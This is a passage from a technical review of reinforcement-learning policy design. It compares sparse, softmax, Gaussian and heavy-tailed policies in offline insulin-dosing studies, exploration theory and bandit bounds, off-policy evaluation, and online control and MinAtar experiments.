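### Fitting the policy to recorded decisions

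Li and colleagues learn offline. At the solution, the following equation holds for every state and action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big] - \lambda\big(2\pi(a \mid s)-1\big) - \eta(s) + \varpi(s,a) = V(s)$$

Here $\eta(s)$ is a correction for each state. The term $\varpi(s,a)$ is zero for actions in the support, and for an excluded action it equals the distance between the action's value and the threshold. Nachum and colleagues needed a similar extra term for actions that sparsemax excluded. The equation applies to any recorded action, whichever policy chose it, and contains no logarithm that could become infinite.

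Training adjusts the values to make the two sides agree. Each decision in the record has only one observed next state, so squaring the difference between the sides would also count random variation in that state as error. The method instead multiplies the differences from two separate time steps, giving more weight to pairs with similar states and doses, so that the random variation averages out.

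In practice, the method models the value only as a parabola in the action, $-e^{f_1(s)}a^2+f_2(s)\,a+f_3(s)$, where each $f$ is a weighted sum of state features. It then computes the policy from the formulas above. This policy always has a single region, so the experiments didn't test whether the method can find several.

The theory's guarantees for this sparse policy also require data from a full-support policy, one that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Uniformly random doses in a simulation meet that condition, but doses chosen to treat real patients are unlikely to.

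### Simulated dosing

Li and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. Environments I and II have two state variables and allow doses from 0 to 1. The reward has a single peak in Environment I and multiple peaks in Environment II. Environments III and IV have eight state variables and allow any real number as a dose, although the recorded doses were uniformly distributed between −100 and 100.

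Environment III represents a drug that is toxic at high doses and ineffective at low ones. With the dose rescaled to $d = a/100$, the reward is

$$r = -e^{(s'_1+s'_5)/2}\,d^2 + 2\,(s'_2+s'_3+s'_6+s'_7+0.5)\,d + s'_4+s'_8$$

where $s'_1$ to $s'_8$ are the next state's variables. A higher dose tends to raise the first four and lower the other four. Environment IV has the same dynamics but a reward built from cubes of the state variables. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* later used the same simulation to test a different way of training sparse policies.

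Each dataset contained 25 or 50 patients with 24 or 36 decisions each, or 600 to 1,800 decisions in total. The researchers repeated every experiment 50 times and scored each learned policy on 100 new simulated patients over 100 decisions. They compared seven other methods:

- Soft Actor-Critic and BEAR, which use Gaussian policies
- DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy
- Greedy-GQ and V-learning, which divide the dose range into 20 bins
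- CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of uncertain actions
- IQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns

The quasi-optimal method had the highest returns in all four environments, and its returns varied relatively little between runs. It still had the highest returns when the data increased to 10,000 decisions.

They attribute the method's lead to its restricted support, since Gaussian policies give some density to poor doses. That cannot explain why the method also beat DDPG, whose deterministic policy has no tails. Another likely reason is that the fitted value function has much the same shape as the reward in Environments I and III, which is a parabola in the dose with an exponential coefficient. The deep learning methods had to learn that shape with neural networks from a small dataset. The method also did best in Environments II and IV, where the reward does not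 match the model, but a model with few parameters also has an advantage when data are scarce. The comparison did not include a Gaussian policy computed from the same fitted parabola, which would have isolated the effect of the support.

The researchers measured safety by the spread of total rewards across individual simulated patients. The quasi-optimal method produced fewer very low totals than Soft Actor-Critic and about as few as CQL and IQN. A low total can reflect a toxic dose or many slightly poor ones, and the researchers did not count harmful doses separately.

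### The Ohio diabetes study

The OhioT1DM dataset contains eight weeks of records for each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each person and treated each day as one sequence of decisions. The state consisted of the glucose level, carbohydrate intake and either acceleration or heart rate, and the action was an insulin dose within a fixed range. For a glucose level $G$ in mg/dL, the reward was

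$$r = \begin{cases} -(G-140)^{1.1}/30 & \text{if } G>140\\ -(G-80)^2/30 & \text{if } G<80\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty for a reading 20 below the target range is about 15 times the penalty for one 20 above it, because low blood sugar is dangerous.

The researchers trained each method on 10 or 20 randomly chosen days per person and repeated this 50 times. The table averages their results for the 12 people, given as improvements in estimated discounted return over the recorded treatment.

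| Method | Average improvement | People for whom it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-optimal | 17.8 | 9 |
| IQN | 16.5 | 0 |
| CQL | 16.4 | 2 |
| DDPG | 14.8 | 0 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 14.3 | 1 |
| BEAR | 14.3 | 0 |
| V-learning | 12.5 | 0 |
| Greedy-GQ | 12.2 | 0 |

Some of the nine wins were narrow, such as 15.4 against 15.2 for IQN. The deterministic DDPG policy did only slightly better than the Gaussian ones, so sampling actions from the tails seems to explain little of the gap between the quasi-optimal method and Soft Actor-Critic. All the returns come from value functions fitted to the records, because no patient received the recommended doses.

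In a separate safety test, the researchers selected the recorded states that had led to glucose outside the range 80 to 140 and drew new doses from each learned policy. They then predicted the next glucose level with a model fitted to the same records. Over 1,000 simulated transitions, the predicted level was in range 82.2% of the time for the quasi-optimal policy, 67.3% for IQN and 44.6% for Soft Actor-Critic.

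This test covers only moments when the recorded treatment failed, so it cannot show whether the new policy would do worse when that treatment worked. It evaluates glucose only one step ahead and counts low and high glucose as equally unsafe, although the reward penalizes low glucose far more. It also relies on the fitted model being accurate for doses the patients may rarely have taken.

For one recorded state with a glucose level of 217, the quasi-optimal policy's support ran from 3.15 to 6.19 units of insulin. IQN spread its doses more widely, and Soft Actor-Critic gave noticeable density to doses that Li and colleagues considered too low or too high. The fitted parabola and $\lambda$ set the edges of the quasi-optimal range, with no medical limit in the calculation, so its narrowness doesn't show that the doses are safe. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for the highest estimated return,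 after correcting for the bonus, rather than for the safety of the doses it allowed. Their ethics statement calls for further validation in controlled settings and warns against using the algorithm alone or in place of human experts.

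## What zero probability costs in exploration

A sparse policy can keep an agent from finding the best action, because an action with zero probability produces no data that could correct a low estimate of its value. The theory supports the claim that this harm comes from excluding an action permanently on weak evidence. That is narrower than the common view, described in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, that sparse policies are "inherently handicapped" when they have to explore. Full-support policies can cause the same harm, and some of the best exploration methods give zero probability to all but one action at every step.

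### A good action with a bad estimate

In the four-action example, the estimated scaled values were 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0, and sparsemax chose the first two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the third action's true value is 1.5, its estimate of 0.2 comes from one unlucky try, and the other three estimates are correct. Sparsemax never tries the third action again, while softmax tries it about 19% of the time.

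If each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1.5, a softmax agent ranks the third action highest after ten tries, which take about 39 decisions on average. The table gives the average true value per decision, in units of the temperature, before and after the agent corrects the estimate.

| Policy | Third action estimated at 0.2 | Third action estimated at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.92 | 1.36 |
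| Softmax | 0.91 | 1.11 |

Sparsemax loses 0.44 per decision while it is trapped, compared with a sparsemax policy that has correct estimates. Softmax loses 0.25 by the same comparison, even after its own estimates are correct, because it still sometimes chooses poor actions. At this temperature, sparsemax therefore gets more reward in the long run if it falls into the trap less than about 57% of the time. A softmax policy that lowers its temperature after learning could avoid most of its loss.

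Neither more data from the same policy nor an exact policy gradient helps sparsemax. If the scaled values are the policy's parameters, a small change in the third value doesn't change any probability, so the slope of the expected reward with respect to that value is zero. For softmax, the slope is the third action's probability times its advantage over the policy's average, or $0.19 \times (1.5-0.91) \approx 0.11$, so a gradient step raises that action's probability.

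Several things could bring the third action back:

- The temperature rises by a factor of more than 1.4.
- The estimates for the first two actions fall by a total of more than 0.4. This can happen by chance if rewards are noisy and the learning rate stays constant.
- Another policy supplies data. With the learning rate above, two outside tries would lift the estimate from 0.2 to 0.45, past the threshold of 0.4.
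- The agent re-evaluates the old try. If the third action looked bad only because the agent acted poorly afterwards, an off-policy method that stores its experience can raise the estimate as its later decisions improve.

A neural network may also shift the estimate while learning about other actions or states, though it could just as easily lower it.

Giving an action zero probability does not trap an agent that knows the value of every action. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent (2022)* proves that repeated updates with the squared-distance penalty described earlier reach an optimal policy in finitely many steps. If the policy starts with probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 and the updates use the true values, the third action's probability rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.95 and then 1.

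### How many tries an action needs

The classic convergence results require an agent to try every action infinitely often. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved this kind of result for SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. SARSA moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. With a table of values and suitable learning rates, it converges to an optimal policy if the agent meets two conditions:

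1. It takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

An agent that is greedy from the start generally breaks the first condition, and a sparsemax policy can too. Giving every action a positive probability isn't enough to meet the condition, because an action's probabilities over successive visits to a state must add up to infinity, as Singh and colleagues show.

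Suppose that an agent takes some action with probability $1/(i+1)$ on its $i$th visit to a state. The sum is infinite, and the chance that it has never taken the action after $n$ visits is $1/(n+1)$, which shrinks to zero. If the probability is $1/(i+1)^2$ instead, the sum is finite and

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The action has positive probability on every visit, yet half of all such agents never take it.

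This limits how quickly a softmax policy's temperature can fall. In the schedule that Singh and colleagues derive, the temperature after $n$ visits is the largest gap between estimated action values divided by $\ln n$. After a million visits, the temperature is still about 7% of that gap.

The condition on visits doesn't require every action to have positive probability on every visit. An agent could follow a sparse policy and choose uniformly only on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would make 20 such choices in its first million visits but still try every action infinitely often. For Q-learning, whose estimates don't depend on which action the agent takes next, that is enough exploration for the values to converge, though possibly very slowly.

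Permanent full support also has a drawback for an on-policy learner, whose value estimates include the losses from its own exploratory mistakes. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, one route is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of its actions are exploratory, the first route is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first passes through a state where a random action can lose significant reward.

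Singh and colleagues also study policies that assign fixed probabilities to actions by rank, such as 70% to the action with the highest estimate and 30% to the next. SARSA finds the best policy of this kind if every rank has positive probability. This guarantee doesn't cover a sparse version that gives the lower ranks zero probability.

### The logarithmic lower bound

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how much trying is unavoidable in a bandit problem, where the agent makes the same decision repeatedly and the state never changes. Regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions*, describe the bound as growing with the logarithm of the number of steps and depending on the KL divergence between the actions' reward distributions. In its usual form, it is

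$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_*)}$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the agent takes an inferior action $a$ in $T$ decisions, $P_a$ is that action's reward distribution and $P_*$ is the best action's. It applies to any method whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on all problems of the given type.

Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time. The divergence is about 0.0204, so the agent has to take the worse action about $49\ln T$ times in $T$ decisions. This is roughly 340 times in 1,000 decisions and 680 times in a million, although the bound is exact only in the limit.

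Lai and Robbins's result counts against any method that permanently drops actions after a fixed number of tries. On some problems, such a method has a fixed chance of dropping the best action, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$. But the required share of tries shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and is 0.07% at a million decisions in this example. The bound also constrains only the total number of tries, not the probabilities at any one step.

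### Committing too early with full support

Policy gradient methods can get stuck on a poor action even with a softmax policy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) demonstrated this with the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update so that learning doesn't slow down as the policy becomes more certain. TRPO and PPO build on this method.

The bandit had two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. Before each update, the method subtracted a baseline of −1 from the reward, so even a reward of 0 became positive and made the action more likely. The researchers ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse action in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

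We can calculate the chance of getting stuck exactly. Suppose the agent draws the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With a step size of $\eta$, each draw of the worse action lowers $\theta$ by $\eta/(1-p)$. Starting from $\theta=-1$, or $p \approx 0.27$, with $\eta = 0.5$, ten such draws in a row reduce $p$ to about 0.0017. Multiplying the chances of drawing the worse action at every step gives about a 48% chance that the agent draws it forever. Chung and colleagues prove a lower bound on this chance, which is 38% here.

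Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. The test assumes that the agent draws the same action every time and measures how fast the total probability of all other actions falls. The method's committal rate for that action is the largest $k$ for which this probability falls at least as fast as $1/t^k$ after $t$ draws. An agent can be sure of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

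The reason, as in the work of Singh and colleagues, is that the agent may never draw the other actions again if their probabilities add up to a finite total over time. The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1 and converges to the best policy. The natural gradient's rate is infinite, because the other actions' probabilities fall exponentially, and it can settle permanently on any action.

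A sparse policy that gives an inferior action probability 1 after finitely many draws also has an infinite rate, so it fails the test. A softmax policy trained with the natural gradient fails it too. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since a policy that never changes passes without learning anything.

Mei and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, an on-policy method that is sure to find the best policy can't converge faster than $1/t$, so any faster method has some chance of failing. This holds even when rewards contain no noise, so it is separate from the Lai–Robbins bound. Running a fast method several times and keeping the best result reduces the risk. If each run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time.

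The choice of baseline also affects whether a policy gets stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization (2023)* shows that subtracting the policy's average value makes the natural gradient converge to the best policy, because the policy then concentrates its probability on one action more slowly.

Chung and colleagues tried a version that adjusts the probabilities directly and projects them back onto the simplex, so that some can become exactly zero. Low baselines again favoured inferior actions, and high ones helped the policy find the best action. To see why, suppose that three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the policy always takes the second, and the step size is 0.1. With a baseline of 1, the reward of 0.7 is below the baseline, so the update lowers the second action's probability to 0.97. The projection then changes the policy to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, which brings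 back both missing actions. With a baseline of 0, the update raises the probability above 1 and the projection returns it to 1, so the policy still always takes the second action.

The usual baseline, the policy's own average reward, is also 0.7 here, so the update is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change. A softmax policy with the same baseline never reaches that point, which is an advantage of full support.

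### Exploring with a separate policy

An agent can avoid these traps by collecting data with a behaviour policy that differs from the policy it is training. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the behaviour policy keeps trying every action and the updates correct for the difference between the two policies. For example, the agent could follow the policy it is training 90% of the time and choose uniformly at random otherwise. The behaviour policy's smallest action probability may also shrink over time, but it must do so more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

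*Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning (2025)* likewise requires only the behaviour policy to explore. Its assumptions allow updates with the squared-distance penalty, so the trained policy can be sparse. But while collecting data, the agent still has to take the actions that the trained policy excludes.

### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Zero probabilities in a behaviour policy can also mislead anyone who later uses its records to judge a different policy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied this problem for single decisions, such as which film to recommend. The standard method reweights each recorded reward:

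$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ is the policy being evaluated. If $\pi$ takes an action twice as often as $\pi_0$ did, each recorded reward for that action counts double. The estimate is correct on average if $\pi_0$ gives positive probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, a requirement called coverage.

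Without coverage, the estimate leaves out the missing actions' contribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(\pi)] - R(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid s)=0}\pi(a \mid s)\,\bar{r}(s,a)\right]$$

where $\bar{r}(s,a)$ is the average reward. The method in effect assumes that every missing action earns zero.

Suppose the trapped sparsemax policy in the four-action example produced the records, and treat the true values as rewards. A policy that always takes the third action is worth 1.5, but its estimate is 0 because the records lack that action. A uniform policy is worth 0.575, and its estimate is 0.45. The error is smaller for the uniform policy because the records also lack the fourth action, whose negative reward offsets part of the third action's reward.

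When all rewards are negative, the same error makes unrecorded actions look good. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions with a reward of −1 on 60% of decisions, its estimated value is also −0.1. More data of the same kind can't show which policy is better. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from choosing the wrong policy can be as large as the greatest share of unrecorded actions in any candidate policy.

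Coverage is easier to satisfy when the policy under evaluation is sparse, because the records need to include only the actions it might take. It is harder to satisfy when the behaviour policy is sparse. One remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues test is to give every unrecorded action zero probability in the new policy. This removes the bias but also rules out any good action that the old policy never took. If an organisation trains each new policy this way, using only the previous policy's records, an action that drops out can never return. Their other remedies are to predict the missing rewards or to allow only policies that rarely take unrecorded actions.

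### Probabilities too small to matter

A policy with full support can still never take some of its actions in practice. If the softmax temperature in the four-action example is cut to a twentieth, the probability of the third action drops from 19% to about one in nine million. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would take about 25 years on average to try it. Sparsemax at the original temperature excludes the action completely, but it is hard to see how that differs in practice.

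Small probabilities also make evaluation from records less reliable. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 0.0001, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 records don't include it, and a record that does may get a weight of up to 10,000. The estimate is correct on average but varies too much to be of much use.

Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the smallest action probability shrinks. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) describes a bound on the number of samples one method needs, which grows at least with the inverse square of that probability. Making the probability 10 times smaller therefore makes the bound at least 100 times larger.

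The usual assumption that every action has positive probability can fail, because an on-policy method may converge to a deterministic policy. Forcing the policy to take random actions can require many samples. When earlier researchers applied this directly to policy gradients, halving the permitted error took 16 times as many samples. Later methods need four times as many, some of them without forced exploration. Ju and Lan achieve the same rate without needing to know the problem's difficulty in advance, provided that at least one optimal policy explores enough.

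### Exploring according to uncertainty

Neither softmax nor sparsemax accounts for how much evidence supports an estimate. In the four-action example, softmax gives the third action a probability of 19% and sparsemax gives it zero, whether the action's estimate of 0.2 comes from one try or a thousand.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and take the action with the highest total. In a common version, for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the action with the largest

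$$\hat{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\hat{r}_a$ is the action's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it and $t$ is the total number of decisions. Suppose that one action has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 tries and another 0.3 over 10. Their totals are about 0.72 and 1.48, so the agent takes the action that looks worse. If the averages don't change, it continues until that action has had about 80 tries, and then returns to it only occasionally.

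Apart from ties, UCB gives probability 1 to one action and zero to the rest at every step. It still achieves logarithmic regret because an action's exploration bonus keeps growing until the agent tries that action again.

Thompson sampling draws a value for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. If the agent is sure one action is worth 1.0 and estimates another at 0.2, with a standard error of 1 after one try, it takes the uncertain action 21% of the time. After ten tries with the same average, the standard error is 0.32 and the agent takes that action about 0.6% of the time. The policy may keep full support, but its probabilities depend on the evidence and no one has to set a minimum probability. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have lower regret in ordinary bandits than the gradient methods in their study, though gradient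 methods extend more naturally to sequences of decisions.

### Dropping an action at a known error rate

An agent can even exclude actions permanently if it waits for strong enough evidence. In the Successive Elimination method of Even-Dar and colleagues, the agent tries every remaining action once per round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. After $t$ rounds, it computes a margin of error:

$$\rho_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,n\,t^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

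where $n$ is the number of actions, $\delta$ is the error rate that the designer will accept and $c$ is a constant greater than 4. The agent drops any action whose average is at least $2\rho_t$ below the highest average.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its true value. For one action after $t$ tries, it gives

$$P\big(|\hat{r}_a-\bar{r}_a| \ge \rho_t\big) \le 2e^{-2t\rho_t^2} \le \frac{2\delta}{c\,n\,t^2}$$

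The sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is about 1.64, so the chance that this action's average is ever off by $\rho_t$ or more is at most $3.3\,\delta/(cn)$, which is less than $\delta/n$. The chance that this happens for any of the $n$ actions is therefore below $\delta$. If every average stays within $\rho_t$ of its true value, no inferior action's average can exceed the best action's by $2\rho_t$, so the best action is never eliminated.

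With four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $c=5$, the agent must try each action 57 times before it can drop any, even one that always earns 0 when another always earns 1. If the true gap is 0.5, the agent is sure to drop the worse action by about 1,300 tries of each, as long as the averages stay within their margins. If the averages are close to their true values, about 280 tries of each are enough.

The method is more cautious than necessary. The middle expression in the inequality equals $2(\delta/(cnt^2))^2$, which is far smaller than the right-hand side, so the real error rate in this example is below 0.01%, compared with the guaranteed limit of 5%. Dividing by $2t$ instead of $t$ inside the square root keeps the 5% guarantee and reduces the number of tries from 1,300 to about 600.

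A fixed error rate still conflicts with the Lai–Robbins bound over an unlimited period, because a 5% chance of losing the best action forever makes the expected loss grow in proportion to time. If the designer knows the number of decisions $T$ in advance, setting $\delta=1/T$ resolves the conflict. The number of tries then grows with $\ln T$, as the bound requires.

Even-Dar and colleagues extend the method to sequences of decisions by calculating an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value. The agent drops an action when its upper estimate falls below another action's lower estimate in the same state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never drops an optimal action in any state.

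### Excluding an action for now

A sparse policy can use uncertainty too. Suppose the agent in the four-action example adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N_a}$ to each scaled value before applying sparsemax. It has tried the first two actions 100 times each and the other two once each. The adjusted values are 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.17, 0.47 and 0. The agent now tries the third action more than twice as often as it did with softmax, and it still never tries the fourth.

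If the third action's true value is only 0.2, it drops out again after about 12 tries. That many tries provide much better evidence than one, but still far less than Successive Elimination would require. A bonus that grows with $\ln t$, as in UCB, would eventually readmit any action the agent had excluded by mistake.

The case against zero probability is strongest when a policy relies only on its current estimates, learns only from its own actions and has no way to readmit an action it has excluded. An agent with such a policy can underestimate a good action, exclude it and never correct the mistake. Changing any one of these conditions can prevent this. A full-support policy can still lose a good action, since the action's probability may fall too fast for the agent ever to try it again.

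All of these remedies assume that the agent can try bad actions, often dozens of times, without serious harm. They suit the office robot's side corridor but not its staircase. Elimination also assumes that rewards don't change. If builders later replace the staircase with a ramp, a robot that has permanently excluded that route won't learn of the change.

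## What online experiments show about sparse, Gaussian and heavy-tailed policies

In several experiments where agents had to explore for themselves, sparse and heavy-tailed policies learned faster than the usual Gaussian ones. Most of these gains come from small simulated tasks, and they depend on the learning algorithm. Sparse policies have done poorly in some video games, and heavy-tailed policies take extreme actions much more often than Gaussian ones.

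### Twelve comparisons on three control tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared five kinds of policy on three standard tasks, each with a single number as its action:

- In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses one point per step until it reaches the goal.
- In Acrobot, a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum has to swing the free end up, also at a cost of one point per step.
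- In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, with penalties for angle, speed and torque.

They ran each task with Soft Actor-Critic, Greedy Actor-Critic and two versions of Tsallis Advantage Weighted Actor-Critic (TAWAC), which made 12 settings. TAWAC raises the log-probability of sampled actions and gives each one the weight

$$\exp_{q'}\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

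An action whose value is more than $\tau$ below $V(s)$ gets no weight when $q'=0$, whereas even very poor actions keep some weight when $q'=2$.

The five policies were a Gaussian, a Beta, a sparse q-Gaussian with $q=0$, a heavy-tailed q-Gaussian with $q=2$, and Student's t. The Student's t policy learned its tail parameter $\nu$ as well as its centre and spread. It started with very heavy tails, near $\nu=1$, and could become almost Gaussian if $\nu$ rose to about 30.

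For each policy in each setting, the researchers tried 36 combinations of learning rates and temperature, with five runs per combination (or ten, according to a table). They chose the combination with the largest area under its learning curve, which reflects both how fast the policy learned and how well it performed at the end. They then discarded those runs and tested the chosen combination on new random seeds. The paper gives the number of seeds as 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

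Student's t beat the Gaussian in 75% of the settings, and the sparse q-Gaussian did so in 66%. No other policy beat the Gaussian in more than half. Student's t was the best of all five policies in 5 of the 12 settings. The Gaussian was best in only one, Acrobot with TAWAC at $q'=0$, where the sparse q-Gaussian had almost the same learning curve.

Twelve settings are too few to be conclusive. If each comparison were a coin toss, a policy would beat the Gaussian in at least 9 of the 12 about 7% of the time, and in at least 8 about 19% of the time. The settings also share three tasks, so they are not independent. The paper describes Student's t as 75% more likely to do better than the Gaussian, but Student's t did better in 75% of the settings (9 of 12), which is a different statistic and applies only to these tasks and algorithms.

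The results also don't show that heavy tails are better in general. For a one-dimensional action, the q-Gaussian with $q=2$ is the Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with $\nu=1$. This policy didn't beat the Gaussian in most settings, but Student's t with adjustable tails did, so the benefit may come from being able to change the tails during training.

On Mountain Car, the Beta was the best policy with Soft Actor-Critic, and the sparse q-Gaussian was the best with TAWAC. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Beta did well because it can be skewed, while the other four policies are symmetric. A skewed policy can more closely match the softmax target that Soft Actor-Critic trains it to approximate. Across all the tasks, however, the Beta generally did no better than the Gaussian.

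Sparse policies were also slower to run. Drawing 100,000 actions for HalfCheetah took 107 seconds with the sparse q-Gaussian, 72 with the heavy-tailed one and 28 with the Gaussian.

### A Gaussian that narrowed early

Zhu and colleagues also plotted how the policies changed in the starting state of Mountain Car during training with Greedy Actor-Critic. Within the first 40,000 steps, or 10% of training, the Gaussian narrowed to almost a single action, while both q-Gaussians remained more random.

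One likely cause is the training loss. Greedy Actor-Critic makes the best of the proposed actions more probable and gives its main policy no entropy bonus. If those actions lie close together, a narrower Gaussian fits them better. Its updates also become more erratic as it narrows. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, the slope of the log-density with respect to the mean has magnitude $1/\sigma$, which is 2 when $\sigma=0.5$ and 20 when $\sigma=0.05$.

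Student's t responds less to distant actions. The slope of its log-density with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{\partial\ln\pi}{\partial\mu} = \frac{(\nu+1)(a-\mu)}{\nu\sigma^2+(a-\mu)^2}$$

A Student's t policy draws distant actions more often than a Gaussian policy, but each one moves the policy's centre much less. For an action $10\sigma$ from the centre, the slope of the log-density with respect to the centre is about $0.2/\sigma$ for a Student's t with $\nu=1$, compared with $10/\sigma$ for a Gaussian.

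Early narrowing does harm when the policy settles on a poor action, but it isn't always a failure, since the best policy in a fully observed task can be deterministic. The plot covers one state, one task and one algorithm, so it shows that a Gaussian can collapse but not how often it does. A designer can prevent complete collapse by setting a minimum spread. Shah and colleagues give the example of keeping the variance above 0.001, which keeps the standard deviation above about 0.03.

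A strong entropy bonus can cause the opposite problem. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (He, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Gaussian over all real numbers has no stable width if the temperature is more than twice the largest possible reward. The bonus pushes $\sigma$ up with a slope of $\tau/\sigma$, while the reward can push it down with a slope of at most about $r_{\max}/\sigma$, so the policy keeps widening. A bounded policy such as a Beta can't widen past its range, so a temperature that makes a Gaussian widen indefinitely may not harm it.

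### Sparsemax in value-based methods

Nachum and colleagues found that sparsemax learned faster than softmax when there were many actions, but other experiments have been less favourable to sparsemax. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values with a neural network and derives its policy from them. Tsallis-DQN applies sparsemax to those values.

Two papers by the same four researchers tested Tsallis-DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that Tsallis-DQN failed to learn meaningful behaviour on Seaquest, Asterix and Freeway. Both that paper and *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* attribute the poor results of such methods to insufficient exploration.

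Both papers start from Munchausen DQN, a successful softmax method that adds a multiple of $\tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward. Under softmax, $\tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ equals the action's value minus the state's value. Adding the multiple to the reward has the same effect as penalising each new policy for its KL divergence from the previous one, which helps errors in past value estimates cancel out.

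Sparsemax breaks this equivalence, and the logarithm is undefined for the actions it gives zero probability. Adding $10^{-8}$ to every probability makes the formula computable, but every excluded action then gets a logarithm of −18.4, however far its value was below the threshold. With this change, learning curves were almost flat on most tasks, including the simple pole-balancing task CartPole.

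The two papers replace the logarithm with different terms:

| Method | Term added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Munchausen DQN with sparsemax | $\beta\tau\ln(\pi(a \mid s)+10^{-8})$ |
| Tsallis advantage learning | $\beta\left(Q(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b \mid s)Q(s,b)\right)$ |
| q-Munchausen | $\beta\tau\,(\pi(a \mid s)-1)$ |

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the added term. Tsallis advantage learning compares an action's value with the policy's average, so it still distinguishes slightly bad actions from very bad ones. The q-Munchausen method uses the sparse bonus's generalised logarithm, so every excluded action gets the same penalty, $-\beta\tau$.

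Both repairs worked. With three seeds per game, Tsallis advantage learning succeeded on all three games where Tsallis-DQN had failed, and it improved slightly on Breakout and Space Invaders. It performed about as well as the best methods in the comparison, which included the softmax version of Munchausen DQN. With five seeds per game, the q-Munchausen method also made large gains on the three difficult games. Both papers present these results mainly as learning curves, so the exact gains are hard to determine.

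It is less clear that the repairs worked by improving exploration. Tsallis advantage learning widens the gaps between action values. If the policy and the ordinary learning targets stay fixed, repeated updates give

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) = \frac{T(s,a)-T(s,b)}{1-\beta}$$

where $T$ is the target without the added term. At $\beta=0.9$, the setting for MinAtar, every gap becomes ten times as large. In the earlier four-action example, the gap between the best two actions would grow from 0.2 to 2, and sparsemax would always choose the best action. The repaired policy would explore less, not more.

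On MinAtar, Zhu, Chen and colleagues supplemented sparsemax exploration with random actions, whose probability fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 10% of training. The policy that collected the data therefore had full support. The repairs may have helped mostly by making the values less sensitive to errors. Running Tsallis-DQN with more random actions, and no other change, would help separate the two explanations.

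Another result points to errors in the method. Tsallis-DQN got the lowest possible scores on CartPole and a lunar landing task with an entropy index of 1.5, between softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2, but did relatively well at an index of 2. An intermediate policy has no obvious reason to explore less than sparsemax, so the failure could be due to the approximation the researchers used at 1.5, where the policy has no simple exact formula.

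### Changing the bonus for a soft robot

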